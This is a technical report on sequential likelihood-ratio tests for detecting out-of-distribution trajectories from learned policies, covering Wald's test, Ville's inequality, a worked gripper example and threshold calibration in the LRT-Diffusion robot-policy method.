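# Sequential likelihood-ratio tests for out-of-distribution trajectories from a learned policy, and how their rejection thresholds are calibrated

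## What the test decides and where it comes from

A sequential likelihood-ratio test compares two probability distributions as explanations of data that arrive one observation at a time. It keeps a running score of how much better the second distribution predicts the data than the first, and rejects the first when the score passes a threshold. The method dates from the 1940s. Machine learning researchers now apply it to policies, which are learned rules that give a probability distribution over actions in each state.

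Suppose a robot arm has learned to put cups on a shelf from a fixed set of recorded episodes, which cover only some of the situations it will meet. A slightly crooked grasp may leave the cup at an angle that appears in none of them. The policy still produces an action, but with little data to support it, and that action can carry the arm further from the recordings. States and actions that lie outside what the reference data support are called out-of-distribution (OOD). An operator wants an alarm before the cup falls. But good episodes also differ from one another, and operators soon switch off an alarm that sounds at every harmless difference.

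The test chooses between two distributions over trajectories. The null hypothesis is the background distribution P, which describes the trajectories that count as normal, here those in the recordings. The test rejects P only when the evidence against it is strong. The alternative Q describes other trajectories, such as those from episodes in which the arm dropped the cup. The Type-I rate, or false-alarm rate, is the probability of rejecting P when P is true, and α is the Type-I rate the user asks for. Power is the probability of rejecting P when Q is true, and the missed-detection rate β is one minus the power. Raising the threshold τ lowers both the Type-I rate and the power.

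Rejecting the background does not always mean that something has gone wrong. *LRT-Diffusion* (2025), a method for steering robot policies, uses a model of good actions as the alternative hypothesis and steers more strongly as evidence for it increases.

A trajectory is the ordered sequence under test, and what counts as one step varies:

- In a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit until an action remains, the steps can be the denoising steps within a single action.
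- For the arm as a whole, they are the successive states and actions of an episode.
- For a language-model agent, they are the agent's successive moves in working on a task.

### Why a ratio

A simpler alarm would use only the background, fitting a density model to the recordings and flagging anything with low probability under it. This fails badly on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on the house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers were more likely under the model by an average of about 3,300 bits per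 image. Two other classes of generative model behaved the same way.

*WAIC, but Why?* (2018) reported the same failure and gave a general reason for it. A region can have high density and still contain little of the probability mass. A high-dimensional Gaussian, for example, has its highest density at the mean, but almost none of its samples fall near it.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced part of the problem to generic statistics that outweigh the informative part of an input. In bacterial DNA the likelihood followed the share of the bases G and C; in simple images it followed the number of empty pixels. They therefore trained a second model on randomly corrupted copies of the same data, so that it learned little beyond those generic statistics. They scored each input by the log of the ratio between the first model's likelihood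 and the second's, which cancels what the two models share. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random normal input and a random OOD input in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the OOD data, AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931. On the DNA data it rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755.

Ren and colleagues use "background model" for the second model in their ratio. Their model of normal data is the numerator, so a low ratio marks an input as OOD. In the sequential test, "background" instead refers to the normal distribution itself, which is the denominator, so a high ratio is evidence that the trajectory did not come from it.

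How well a likelihood ratio works depends on its comparison model. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with four ways of corrupting the training images and with the house numbers at nine levels of brightness. With one kind of corruption, the AUROC fell from 0.995 on the darkest images to 0.312 on the brightest. AUROC measures ranking without using a threshold, so even a high value does not help an operator decide where to set the alarm.

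### Adding up the evidence

Write x₁, …, xₜ for the first t steps of a trajectory, and p and q for the densities that P and Q assign to them. The chain rule of probability splits each density into the density of the first step, that of the second given the first, and so on. The ratio splits in the same way, and its logarithm becomes a sum:

ℓₜ = log [q(x₁, …, xₜ) / p(x₁, …, xₜ)] = Σᵢ log [q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)], with i running from 1 to t.

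The test statistic is the cumulative log-likelihood ratio. If the alternative gives the observed action a density of 0.6 and the background gives it 0.2, that step adds log 3, about 1.1. If the densities are swapped, the step subtracts the same amount.

The steps need not be independent, because each term in the sum conditions on everything that came before. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) states the factorisation for data with any dependence. This matters for a robot, whose next state depends heavily on its last action. The sum does require the correct conditional density at each step. Multiplying the unconditional densities of dependent steps would give a different quantity, without the properties derived below.

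For a policy that acts on the current state, the sum often simplifies. The density of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for every action and the environment's probabilities for every next state. If P and Q differ only in the policy, the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving Σᵢ log [π₁(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)], where π₀ and π₁ are the background and alternative policies and aᵢ is the action in state sᵢ. Computing this sum doesn't require a model of the environment. If the environment has changed too, for example because the shelf is now wet, its probabilities no longer cancel, and a sum over actions alone leaves out part of the evidence.

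### One look at the data

In a terminal test, the operator waits until the episode ends and then decides once. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, among all such tests with a given Type-I rate, the one that rejects when q/p ≥ k has the highest power, where k is the constant that produces that rate. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* gives the result in this form, which is Abraham Wald's formulation.

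The proof is short. Let R be the set of trajectories with q ≥ kp, and let S be the rejection set of any other test whose Type-I rate is no higher. Trajectories in R but not in S have q − kp ≥ 0, and those in S but not in R have q − kp < 0. Exchanging S for R can therefore only increase the total of q − kp over the rejection set:

Q(R) − kP(R) ≥ Q(S) − kP(S), and so Q(R) − Q(S) ≥ k[P(R) − P(S)].

When both tests have Type-I rate α, the right-hand side is zero, so R has at least as much power as S. If S has a lower rate, the right-hand side is positive, so R has more power than S.

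Wald's account assumes independent observations, but the argument treats the whole trajectory as a single data point and does not use independence. It does need two fully specified distributions, because computing q/p and finding the k that corresponds to α require both. The time of the decision must also be fixed in advance. An operator who compares ℓ with log k after every step and stops at the first crossing has more chances to reject than the calculation of k allowed for. Ramdas and colleagues note that the statistician Francis Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

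### Wald's test

The demand for a test that could stop early came from the US Navy. According to QuantEcon, statisticians had told Captain Garret Schuyler to compare two projectile designs over a fixed number of paired firings, such as 1,000. He objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer much sooner. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then wartime analysts at Columbia University, could not fully solve the problem and took it to Wald.

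Wald's sequential probability ratio test computes the ratio Λₜ = exp(ℓₜ) after each observation and compares it with two boundaries:

- if Λₜ ≥ (1−β)/α, stop and reject the background;
- if Λₜ ≤ β/(1−α), stop and accept it;
- otherwise, take another observation.

The boundaries follow from two inequalities on the error rates. Let A be the upper boundary and B the lower one, let a and b be the test's actual Type-I and missed-detection rates, and suppose the test always stops eventually. Every trajectory that ends in rejection has q ≥ Ap, and summing over these trajectories gives 1−b ≥ Aa. Every trajectory that ends in acceptance has q ≤ Bp, which likewise gives b ≤ B(1−a). If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities, and setting a = α and b = β would give Wald's values.

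In practice the ratio moves in jumps and usually lands beyond the boundary. Because of this overshoot, the two boundaries do not strictly guarantee the error rates α and β in their formulas. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) gives the bounds that do hold: the Type-I rate is at most α/(1−β), the missed-detection rate is at most β/(1−α), and their sum is at most α+β. At least one of the two rates therefore stays within its target. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the Type-I bound is 0.056, slightly above the target.

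Realised error rates usually fall below their targets. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 runs with the same targets and two well-separated distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The realised error rates were 0.012 and 0.022, and a run lasted 1.59 observations on average. The likelihood ratio overshot the boundaries by a large margin because a single observation could change it so much. A draw of 0.8, for example, multiplies the ratio by 64, while the upper boundary is 18.

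Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that a sequential ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates at least as low, whichever of the two distributions is true. Fischer and Ramdas state this result for independent and identically distributed observations. A robot's steps are neither independent nor identically distributed, so the test may not be optimal for them, although its error bounds still hold.

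The lower boundary also suits monitoring poorly. If the test accepts the background at step 12 and stops, it cannot detect a drift that starts at step 50. Change detection addresses this problem. Setting β = 0 removes the lower boundary and leaves the upper one at 1/α. This one-sided version is called the power-one test because it rejects with probability one given unlimited data from Q, if the observations are independent, as in Wald's setting. A robot's episode ends, so the test's power there is usually below one.

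### A bound for every step at once

The one-sided test keeps its Type-I rate at or below α exactly, with no approximation. The reason is that the likelihood ratio has mean 1 under the background. For any fixed t, integrating over all trajectories x of t steps,

E_P[Λₜ] = ∫ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] dx = ∫ q(x) dx = 1,

provided that p is positive wherever q is. A nonnegative quantity with mean 1 cannot often be large. If it reached a level c with probability greater than 1/c, those cases alone would push the mean above 1. This is Markov's inequality, and with c = e^x for a positive number x it reads

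P(ℓₜ ≥ x) ≤ e^(−x).

*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) credits the statistician Richard Royall with the name "universal bound" for this limit on misleading evidence. The bound holds for any P and Q, and setting x = log(1/α) keeps the Type-I error rate at or below α when the test is applied at one step chosen in advance.

An operator who watches ℓ throughout the episode needs a bound on its running maximum. Adding up the bound over n steps would give n·e^(−x), which is useless for long episodes. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the factor n is unnecessary:

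P(Λₜ ≥ 1/α at some step t) ≤ α.

The proof uses the mean-1 property one step at a time. Given the past, the next factor of the ratio has mean 1 under P, by the same integral applied to the conditional densities, so the expected value of Λₜ is Λₜ₋₁. A process with this property is called a martingale. We then freeze the ratio at the first step where it reaches 1/α, as Williams (2026) also does in *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*. The frozen process still has mean 1 at every step. At step n, that mean is the sum of one part from the trajectories that have crossed 1/α and another from those that have not. Each crossed trajectory has a frozen value of at least 1/α, so the first part is at least P(crossed)/α, and the second part is not negative. Hence P(crossed) ≤ α. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever crossing is also at most α. A test with this property is anytime-valid, which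 means the operator may check as often as they like and stop whenever they like.

The same split shows where the bound is loose. Overshoot makes the first part larger than P(crossed)/α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) isolates the second part as a remainder term. For a likelihood ratio, this term equals the probability, under Q, of not having crossed by step n. The false-alarm rate over an episode of n steps is therefore at most α times the power. A monitor that catches half of the bad episodes raises false alarms at a rate of at most α/2, so part of the allowed rate α goes unused. The same paper derives a boundary between 1 and 1/α that recovers part of this loss when the necessary terms can be computed under the background.

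The bound from Ville's inequality holds for almost any alternative density q, because every density integrates to 1. Ramdas and colleagues describe methods that re-estimate q at every step from the earlier data, and the bound still holds. A poor q only reduces the test's power, but an error in p invalidates the calculation of the likelihood ratio's mean, and therefore the guarantee. Williams notes that a background fitted to data is only an approximation to the single known distribution that the proof assumes.

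The test's power depends on how fast the log-likelihood ratio ℓ rises. If ℓ rises by L per step on average, it reaches the rejection threshold log(1/α) after roughly log(1/α)/L steps. Williams applied this formula to recordings from the mouse brain, with α = 0.05. Rejecting a model with a constant firing rate took about 120 milliseconds of data for a neuron that responded strongly to the direction of the animal's head, and about 11 seconds for a moderately responsive neuron.

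L is an average under the distribution that actually produces the data, which may be neither P nor Q. In that case, L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between distributions) of the true distribution from P, minus its divergence from Q. If a robot fails in a way that Q predicts even worse than P does, ℓ will fall and the alarm will most likely never sound.

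## A test with both distributions known: three thresholds compared

Suppose the robot arm's episode lasts 50 steps and a force sensor in its gripper gives one reading per step, so the trajectory under test is a sequence of 50 readings. Under the background P, the readings are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the alternative Q, in which the grasp is slipping, the mean is 0.283 and nothing else changes. Both distributions are known exactly, so only the threshold τ remains to be chosen. The example is invented and its numbers were calculated for this report, with α = 0.05 throughout.

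Each reading x adds 0.283x − 0.283²/2, or 0.283x − 0.04, to the cumulative log-likelihood ratio ℓ. This increment has mean −0.04 under P and +0.04 under Q, with variance 0.08 under both. After 50 steps, ℓ is normally distributed with variance 4 and mean −2 under P or +2 under Q. The two distributions overlap enough that about 16% of episodes from P end with ℓ above zero.

### One check at the end

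For a terminal test, τ is the value that ℓ exceeds at step 50 in 5% of background episodes. The 95% quantile of a standard normal distribution is 1.645 and the standard deviation of ℓ is 2, so

τ = −2 + 1.645 × 2 = 1.29.

The power is the probability that a normal variable with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 exceeds 1.29. This is Φ(0.355) = 0.64, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, no other terminal test at this Type-I rate has more power.

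### The same threshold at every step

An operator who wants an alarm before the cup falls may keep the threshold at 1.29 and compare ℓ with it after every step. A false alarm then occurs if ℓ reaches 1.29 at any step, even if it is far below that value by step 50.

The probability is easiest to find by treating ℓ as a continuous curve, a Brownian motion with drift. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2018), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums*, give the probability that a Brownian motion crosses a sloped line. Applied to ℓ under the background, with V for the variance of ℓ at the end of the episode (here 4), their formula becomes

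P(max ≥ b) = Φ((−b − V/2)/√V) + e^(−b) Φ((−b + V/2)/√V).

The first term is the probability that ℓ ends above b. The second is the probability that ℓ reaches b but ends below it. When a continuous ℓ reaches b, the likelihood ratio is exactly e^b, so any such crossing is e^b times less probable under P than under Q. From there, ℓ drifts down under P as fast as it drifts up under Q, so the chance of finishing below b under P equals the chance of finishing above b under Q. The second term is therefore e^(−b) times the power of a terminal test with threshold b.

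With b = 1.29 the formula gives 0.050 + 0.275 × 0.639 = 0.226, so an operator who asked for a false-alarm rate of 5% gets about 23%. In more than three quarters of these false alarms, ℓ is back below the threshold when the episode ends, so a terminal test would not have rejected.

Statisticians have long known that repeated checking raises a test's false-positive rate. The online chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites calculations that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969 for a test with a nominal 5% rate. With equally spaced looks at the data, the actual rate is 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports nearly the same rate for 100 looks in a simulated school trial with no true effect. Testing at p < 0.05 after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, produced a false positive in 37.6% of 20,000 runs.

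The false-alarm rate is lower in the gripper example than in the simulated trial, partly because there are fewer looks and only upward deviations count. The thresholds also differ. At each look, the simulated trial uses the critical value for the data collected so far, which makes early rejections easy. Doing the same in the gripper example would set the threshold at 0.43 after the first reading. Keeping it at 1.29 from the start prevents many early false alarms, but far too many remain.

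### Thresholds for repeated checking

If the operator checks at every step, the threshold has to come from the distribution of the running maximum. Setting P(max ≥ b) = 0.05 in the formula and solving numerically gives b = 2.43. Ville's inequality gives log(1/α) = log 20 = 3.00 without any calculation about the episode. This threshold is more general, so it is stricter than necessary here, since ℓ reaches 3.00 within 50 steps in 2.2% of background episodes.

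Each crossing is e^b times as probable under Q as under P, so each test's power is e^b times its Type-I rate. The power is 11.3 × 0.050 = 0.57 for the running-maximum threshold and 20 × 0.0217 = 0.43 for Ville's threshold.

| Threshold | τ | False alarms, one check at step 50 | False alarms, check at every step | Power when used as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | 1.29 | 5.0% | 22.6% | 0.64 |
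| Running maximum | 2.43 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 0.57 |
| Ville | 3.00 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.43 |

The final-value threshold has the highest power, but the operator may use it only once, after step 50, so it works for sorting recorded episodes but not for stopping the arm in time to save the cup. With the running-maximum threshold, the operator may check at any step up to the 50th and stop the arm at the first crossing. This threshold catches about 24% of the slipping episodes by step 25, but its power at step 50 is 7 percentage points lower than the final-value threshold's. Ville's threshold catches only about 13% by step 25, but the operator doesn't have to specify the episode's length beforehand.

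That freedom matters when an episode runs longer than planned. If the operator keeps the threshold at 2.43 and monitors for 100 steps, the false-alarm rate rises to 7.4%, and with unlimited monitoring it approaches 8.8%. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) states the general rule that the probability of having crossed a fixed threshold never falls as the horizon grows, so a threshold calibrated for one horizon is not guaranteed to keep the same false-alarm rate over a longer one.

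The power lost by using Ville's threshold depends on how much evidence an episode provides. Under Q, ℓ rises by an average of 0.04 per step, so it needs about 75 steps to reach 3.00, but these episodes last only 50. If the operator instead plans for 100 steps from the outset, the running-maximum threshold is 2.77 and has a power of 0.80, while Ville's threshold has a power of 0.77. This reduces the gap from 13 percentage points to 3. Calibrating for a fixed horizon therefore helps most when episodes are short and the two distributions are hard to tell apart.

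### Fifty steps instead of a continuous curve

The gripper's ℓ moves in 50 jumps, but the formula assumes a continuous curve, which can cross a threshold and return between two jumps. The true probabilities are therefore somewhat lower than the formula's. Noonan and Zhigljavsky describe David Siegmund's correction, which raises the threshold in the formula by 0.5826 standard deviations of a single step. One step of ℓ has a standard deviation of 0.283, so the correction adds 0.165.

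With the correction, checking the final-value threshold at every step falsely rejects about 18% of background episodes instead of 23%. The running-maximum threshold falls to 2.26 and keeps its power of 0.57. Ville's threshold stays at 3.00, but its false-alarm rate drops to about 1.7% and its power to 0.40. The loss comes from overshoot, since the likelihood ratio at the first crossing averages about 23.6 instead of 20.

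### Where the unused false-alarm rate goes

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* turns this kind of accounting into an equation. Let c be the threshold on the likelihood ratio itself, so that c = e^τ, and let n be the last step of the planned episode. For a likelihood ratio with the correct background,

1 = c · P(crossed by step n) + O + R.

O is the expected overshoot under the background, where episodes that never cross the threshold count as zero. R is the missed-detection rate over those n steps. For more general scores, the identity has a fourth term for any expected decline of the score before it crosses. If we treat the gripper's ℓ as a continuous curve, O is zero, so with Ville's threshold the right-hand side is 20 × 0.0217 + 0.566 = 1.

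Setting c = 1/α and rearranging the identity gives the exact false-alarm rate, α(1 − O − R). The paper's two coin-tossing examples differ in whether O or R is large. In both, the background is a fair coin. The alternative lands heads with probability 0.9 in one example, which runs for 50 tosses, and 0.6 in the other, which runs for 150. Because each toss has only two outcomes, the paper can compute the ratio's whole distribution after each toss and search for the lowest threshold that keeps false rejections at 5%.

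| Heads under the alternative | Tosses | Threshold on the ratio | False rejections | Overshoot O | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 3.50% | 0.300 | 0.9996 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 16.66 | 4.88% | 0.187 | 0.9997 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 20 | 2.95% | 0.050 | 0.6395 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 13.15 | 4.99% | 0.056 | 0.7127 |

With the heavily biased coin, each head multiplies the ratio by 1.8, and the overshoot is large. Lowering the threshold to 16.66 uses up most of the spare false-alarm rate but adds almost no power, because ℓ averages about 18 after 50 tosses under the alternative and nearly every sequence crosses either threshold. With the slightly biased coin, each head multiplies the ratio by only 1.2. Here ℓ averages 3.02 after 150 tosses, barely above log 20, and many sequences end just short of the threshold. Lowering it to 13.15 raises the power by about 7 percentage points. The gripper example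 resembles the slightly biased coin, with even less evidence per episode.

The threshold of 16.66 gives a false-rejection rate of 4.88% rather than exactly 5% because the ratio can take only certain values. Thirteen heads and three tails give a ratio of 16.658, and lowering the threshold enough to reject at that value raises the rate above 5%.

### Why simulation gave 14.29

For most pairs of distributions, we can't compute exactly how often the ratio crosses a threshold. The obvious substitute is to simulate many background trajectories and find the threshold that 5% of their running maxima reach. The paper did this for the heavily biased coin with 2,000,000 simulated sequences and obtained 14.29. An exact count of the sequences that cross this threshold (again this report's own arithmetic) gives a false-rejection rate of about 5.03%, so the threshold is too low.

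The error in the rate is only 0.03 percentage points, about two standard errors for a sample of that size. It moves the threshold a long way because the true rate hardly changes between thresholds of 14.29 and 16.66. The practical harm is tiny here, but the same thing can happen with a few thousand simulated trajectories, where the sampling error is many times larger.

The authors' remedy is to freeze each simulated ratio at its first crossing, as in the proof of Ville's inequality, and to average the values at the last step. The true mean is 1. Crossing sequences are rare and carry large values, so an average below 1 is a sign that the sample contains too few of them. The corrected estimate of the crossing probability is

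simulated crossing frequency + (1 − average frozen ratio)/c.

In this simulation, the correction raised the estimated rate and moved the threshold to 16.66, which is valid. According to the paper, the correction can also lower the estimated rate if the sample is unlucky, and neither estimate is guaranteed to be conservative. The paper does not establish how often the correction helps over repeated simulations.

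In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw B independent background trajectories, sort their running maxima, and use the maximum at rank (1−α)(B+1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 trajectories and α = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest. The maximum of a new background trajectory is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most α. The method requires no formula for the distribution of the maximum, but it ties the threshold to one horizon. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the user might have drawn, so an individual threshold can still be slightly too low, as 14.29 was.

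### Lower thresholds without a fixed horizon

The identity also shows when a threshold below 1/α is safe for unlimited monitoring. Sequences that have not crossed by step n contribute R to the mean of the ratio. A later crossing needs a ratio of at least c, so at most a fraction R/c of all background sequences can still cross:

P(ever crossing) ≤ P(crossed by step n) + R/c.

For the 0.9 coin and a threshold of 16.66, R is 0.0003 and the bound is still 4.88%, so the threshold chosen for 50 tosses is valid for any number of them. For the 0.6 coin and a threshold of 13.15, R is 0.287 and the bound is 7.2%, which is too high to establish whether the threshold remains valid. The paper's own calculation shows that it does not, since the false-rejection rate passes 5% once monitoring continues beyond toss 150.

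Without a horizon, only overshoot allows a lower threshold, because missed detections can still become crossings later. The possible reduction is small in the gripper example. Siegmund's correction gives a threshold of about 2.83 instead of 3.00, which keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% for unlimited monitoring and raises the power over the first 50 steps from 0.40 to 0.43. The paper gives an exact answer for one case, a test between two exponential distributions with rates 1 and 0.8. In that test, a threshold of 20 has a false-rejection rate of 4%. Lowering it to 16 raises the rate to exactly 5% and reduces the average number of observations needed under the alternative from 120.9 to 112.5.

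In a third example from the paper, a test for whether a data stream's distribution has changed, the choice of threshold depends on the horizon. For 200 observations, simulation gives a threshold of 11.20 if monitoring stops there and 18.69 if it may continue. For 2,000 observations, they are 17.69 and 17.75, so fixing the horizon in advance barely lowers the threshold.

Fischer and Ramdas handle overshoot by modifying the test statistic, rather than the thresholds, so that it no longer jumps past them. This improves the one-sided test with threshold 1/α whenever overshoot occurs. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, the drawback is that the modified statistic depends on the threshold it was built for. Lowering the threshold instead leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so an operator can still report it or combine it with evidence from later episodes.

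## LRT-Diffusion: how the test is built into a diffusion policy and calibrated

*LRT-Diffusion*, by Ximan Sun and Xiang Cheng of Duke University, builds the test into the policy that generates the data. The trajectory is the denoising chain of a single action. After each denoising step, ℓ determines how strongly the policy pushes the next version of the action towards a model of good actions. Calibration is harder than in the gripper example because the threshold changes the chain being tested, whereas it had no influence on the gripper's sensor readings.

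### Two heads trained on one dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards and can't try new actions. A second network, the critic, uses the same recordings to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. Its estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the recordings, so a policy guided only by them can drift towards those actions.

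Training a diffusion policy adds Gaussian noise to recorded actions in 50 small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy action, the state and the step number. To choose an action, the sampler starts from pure noise and works through the steps in reverse. At each step, it uses the predicted noise to compute a mean, then draws the next, cleaner version of the action from a normal distribution with that mean and a standard deviation σ that follows a fixed schedule.

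LRT-Diffusion gives the network two output layers, or heads. The background head learns from all the recorded actions. The good head learns only from the 20% with the highest estimated advantage,

A(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s),

where Q̂ is the critic's estimate of future reward after action a in state s, and V̂ is its estimate for the state alone. Subtracting V̂ makes advantages roughly comparable between states, so the method uses one cutoff for the whole dataset. A separate cutoff for each state would be fragile because many states appear only once or with a handful of actions.

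The background P is the distribution of chains sampled with the background head, and the alternative Q is the distribution of chains sampled with the good head. Always using the good head would expose the policy to every error in the critic and its labels, so the test is meant to limit how often the policy departs from P.

The sampler's own formula defines P here, so P is known exactly and there is no error from fitting a background to an outside process. But a low ℓ means only that a chain looks like the background head's output. If the head learned the recordings badly, the final action may still differ from anything in them.

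### The evidence in one denoising step

Let μ_u be the mean from the background head (u for unconditional), μ_c the mean from the good head (c for conditional), and a the version that the sampler draws. For an action with m coordinates, the log density of a under a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² in each coordinate is

−(m/2) log(2πσ²) − ‖a − μ‖²/(2σ²).

Subtracting the background's log density from the alternative's gives the step's contribution to ℓ:

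(‖a − μ_u‖² − ‖a − μ_c‖²)/(2σ²).

The contribution is positive when a is closer to the good head's mean than to the background head's. Suppose an action has one coordinate, the means are 0 for the background head and 0.2 for the good head, and σ is 0.2. A draw of 0.3 adds 1 to ℓ, a draw of −0.1 subtracts 1, and a draw of 0.1, halfway between the means, adds nothing. The starting noise also adds nothing, because it has the same distribution under both heads.

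Equal variances enter the derivation twice. They cancel the first term of the log density, and they cancel the squared length of a when the two squares are expanded. What remains is linear in a, so only movement along the line between the two means changes ℓ. With different standard deviations σ_u and σ_c, the contribution would be

m log(σ_u/σ_c) + ‖a − μ_u‖²/(2σ_u²) − ‖a − μ_c‖²/(2σ_c²),

and an unusually large draw could count as evidence whatever its direction. LRT-Diffusion gives both heads the same σ, so the simpler formula is correct as long as the sampler really uses that σ.

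The Neyman–Pearson argument for the test's optimality holds for any variances, and only the simple formula requires equal ones. LRT-Diffusion makes this correction in its appendix, but its main text repeatedly lists equal variances as a condition for optimality.

### Hard and soft gates

The sampler combines the two means into one,

μ = μ_u + β(μ_c − μ_u),

and draws the next version around it. Here β is the weight given to the good head, not the missed-detection rate of Wald's test. A β of 0 leaves the background head in control, and a β of 1 hands the step to the good head. The gate is the rule that sets β from the evidence so far, up to a cap β_max, which is 1 by default.

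The hard gate sets β to β_max when ℓ ≥ τ and to 0 otherwise. The method actually uses a soft gate,

β = β_max / (1 + e^(−(ℓ−τ)/δ)),

because an abrupt switch is numerically less stable. The parameter δ controls how gradual the transition is, and the experiments use values from 1 to 2. With β_max = 1 and δ = 1, β is 0.12 when ℓ is two units below the threshold, 0.5 at the threshold and 0.88 two units above it. With δ = 2, the corresponding values are 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. As δ shrinks to zero, the soft gate approaches the hard one.

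When β_max and δ are both 1, the soft gate equals e^ℓ/(e^ℓ + e^τ), which is the posterior probability of the good head if the prior odds against it are e^τ to 1. The user's choice of α determines τ and therefore these prior odds. Two other methods for guiding diffusion models also use a posterior probability to set the strength of the guidance. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) updates the posterior at each denoising step by comparing conditional and unconditional predictions. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a posterior to decide how strongly to push a sample away from unwanted content.

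### The calibration loop

The calibration needs the trained network, fixed gate settings and a set of held-out states. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Set τ = +∞, which makes β zero at every step.
2. Draw a state at random from the held-out set, draw the starting noise, and set ℓ = 0.
3. At each of the 50 steps, compute both means, calculate β from the current ℓ, draw the next version of the action around the combined mean, and add the step's contribution to ℓ.
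4. Record the final ℓ and start a new chain, until there are 3,000 to 5,000 values.
5. Set τ to the (1−α) quantile of these values. With α = 0.05, 5% of the chains end above it.
6. Return to step 2 with the new τ in the gate. The default is six passes, with what the paper calls "light momentum" to damp oscillations.
7. Keep the last τ for every later action.

The first pass samples from the background alone. From the second pass on, the gate can steer the simulated chains, although LRT-Diffusion still describes them in its algorithm as chains under the null hypothesis.

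The simulation must use the sampler with its deployed settings, because each setting affects the distribution of ℓ. For example, LRT-Diffusion has an optional critic step that moves each version of the action slightly in the direction that raises Q̂. The two heads then make their next predictions from a different point, which changes every later contribution to ℓ. A threshold calibrated without the critic step would therefore be the quantile of the wrong distribution for a policy that uses the step. Changing β_max or δ after calibration causes the same problem.

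The held-out states must resemble those the robot will meet. Even then, α is the false-activation rate averaged over states, so the rate can be well above α in some states if it is below α in others. The rate is also per action, so at α = 0.05 an episode of 1,000 actions would contain about 50 false activations.

### What 5,000 chains guarantee

The quantile comes from a finite sample, so the true rate can exceed α. The paper bounds the excess with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let F₀(x) be the true probability that the final ℓ is at most x, and let Fₙ(x) be the fraction of n independent simulated chains for which it is. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the two functions differ nowhere by more than

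εₙ = √(log(2/ζ)/(2n)).

The threshold τ is chosen so that Fₙ(τ) is at least 1 − α. Then F₀(τ) is at least 1 − α − εₙ, so the probability that the final ℓ exceeds τ is at most α + εₙ.

At 95% confidence, ζ is 0.05 and log(2/ζ) is 3.69. The margin is 0.025 for 3,000 chains and 0.019 for 5,000. *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies* (Sun, 2026) gives 0.022 for 3,000 chains at 90% confidence. The paper's main experiments use α values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, and the margin is larger than the last three. For α = 0.001 and 5,000 chains, the theorem guarantees only that the rate is at most 0.020, twenty times the target. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million chains.

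The inequality is this loose because it covers every possible threshold at once. A calculation for the chosen quantile alone gives a much tighter bound. With α = 0.001 and 5,000 chains, τ is the sixth-largest value in the sample. The true probability of exceeding the sixth-largest of 5,000 independent values follows a beta distribution, whose 95th percentile is 0.0021. So the sample size is less of a problem for small α than the theorem suggests.

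Both calculations concern new chains from the same pool of held-out states, so simulating more chains doesn't help if the pool is unrepresentative. Both calculations also assume that the sampler stays the same between calibration and use, which is difficult to ensure with the gate.

### How steering adds evidence

To see what the gate does to ℓ, write the sampler's draw as a = μ_u + β(μ_c − μ_u) + σz, where z is standard normal noise. Substituting this into the step formula gives a contribution with

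mean (β − ½)‖μ_c − μ_u‖²/σ² and variance ‖μ_c − μ_u‖²/σ².

The weight β changes the mean but not the variance. At β = 0, ℓ falls on average, as it should when the background hypothesis is true. At β = ½ it has no trend, and at β = 1 it rises as fast as it fell at β = 0. In the one-coordinate example above, the average change per step goes from −0.5 at β = 0 to +0.5 at β = 1.

Once β exceeds ½, a high ℓ keeps the gate open, which moves the action towards μ_c and raises ℓ further. With β_max = 1, this feedback begins exactly when ℓ passes τ. A high ℓ at the end of the chain is therefore weak evidence that the good head suits the state, since the gate may have produced much of that value. Capping β at ½ would prevent ℓ from rising on average, but the good head would never have full control.

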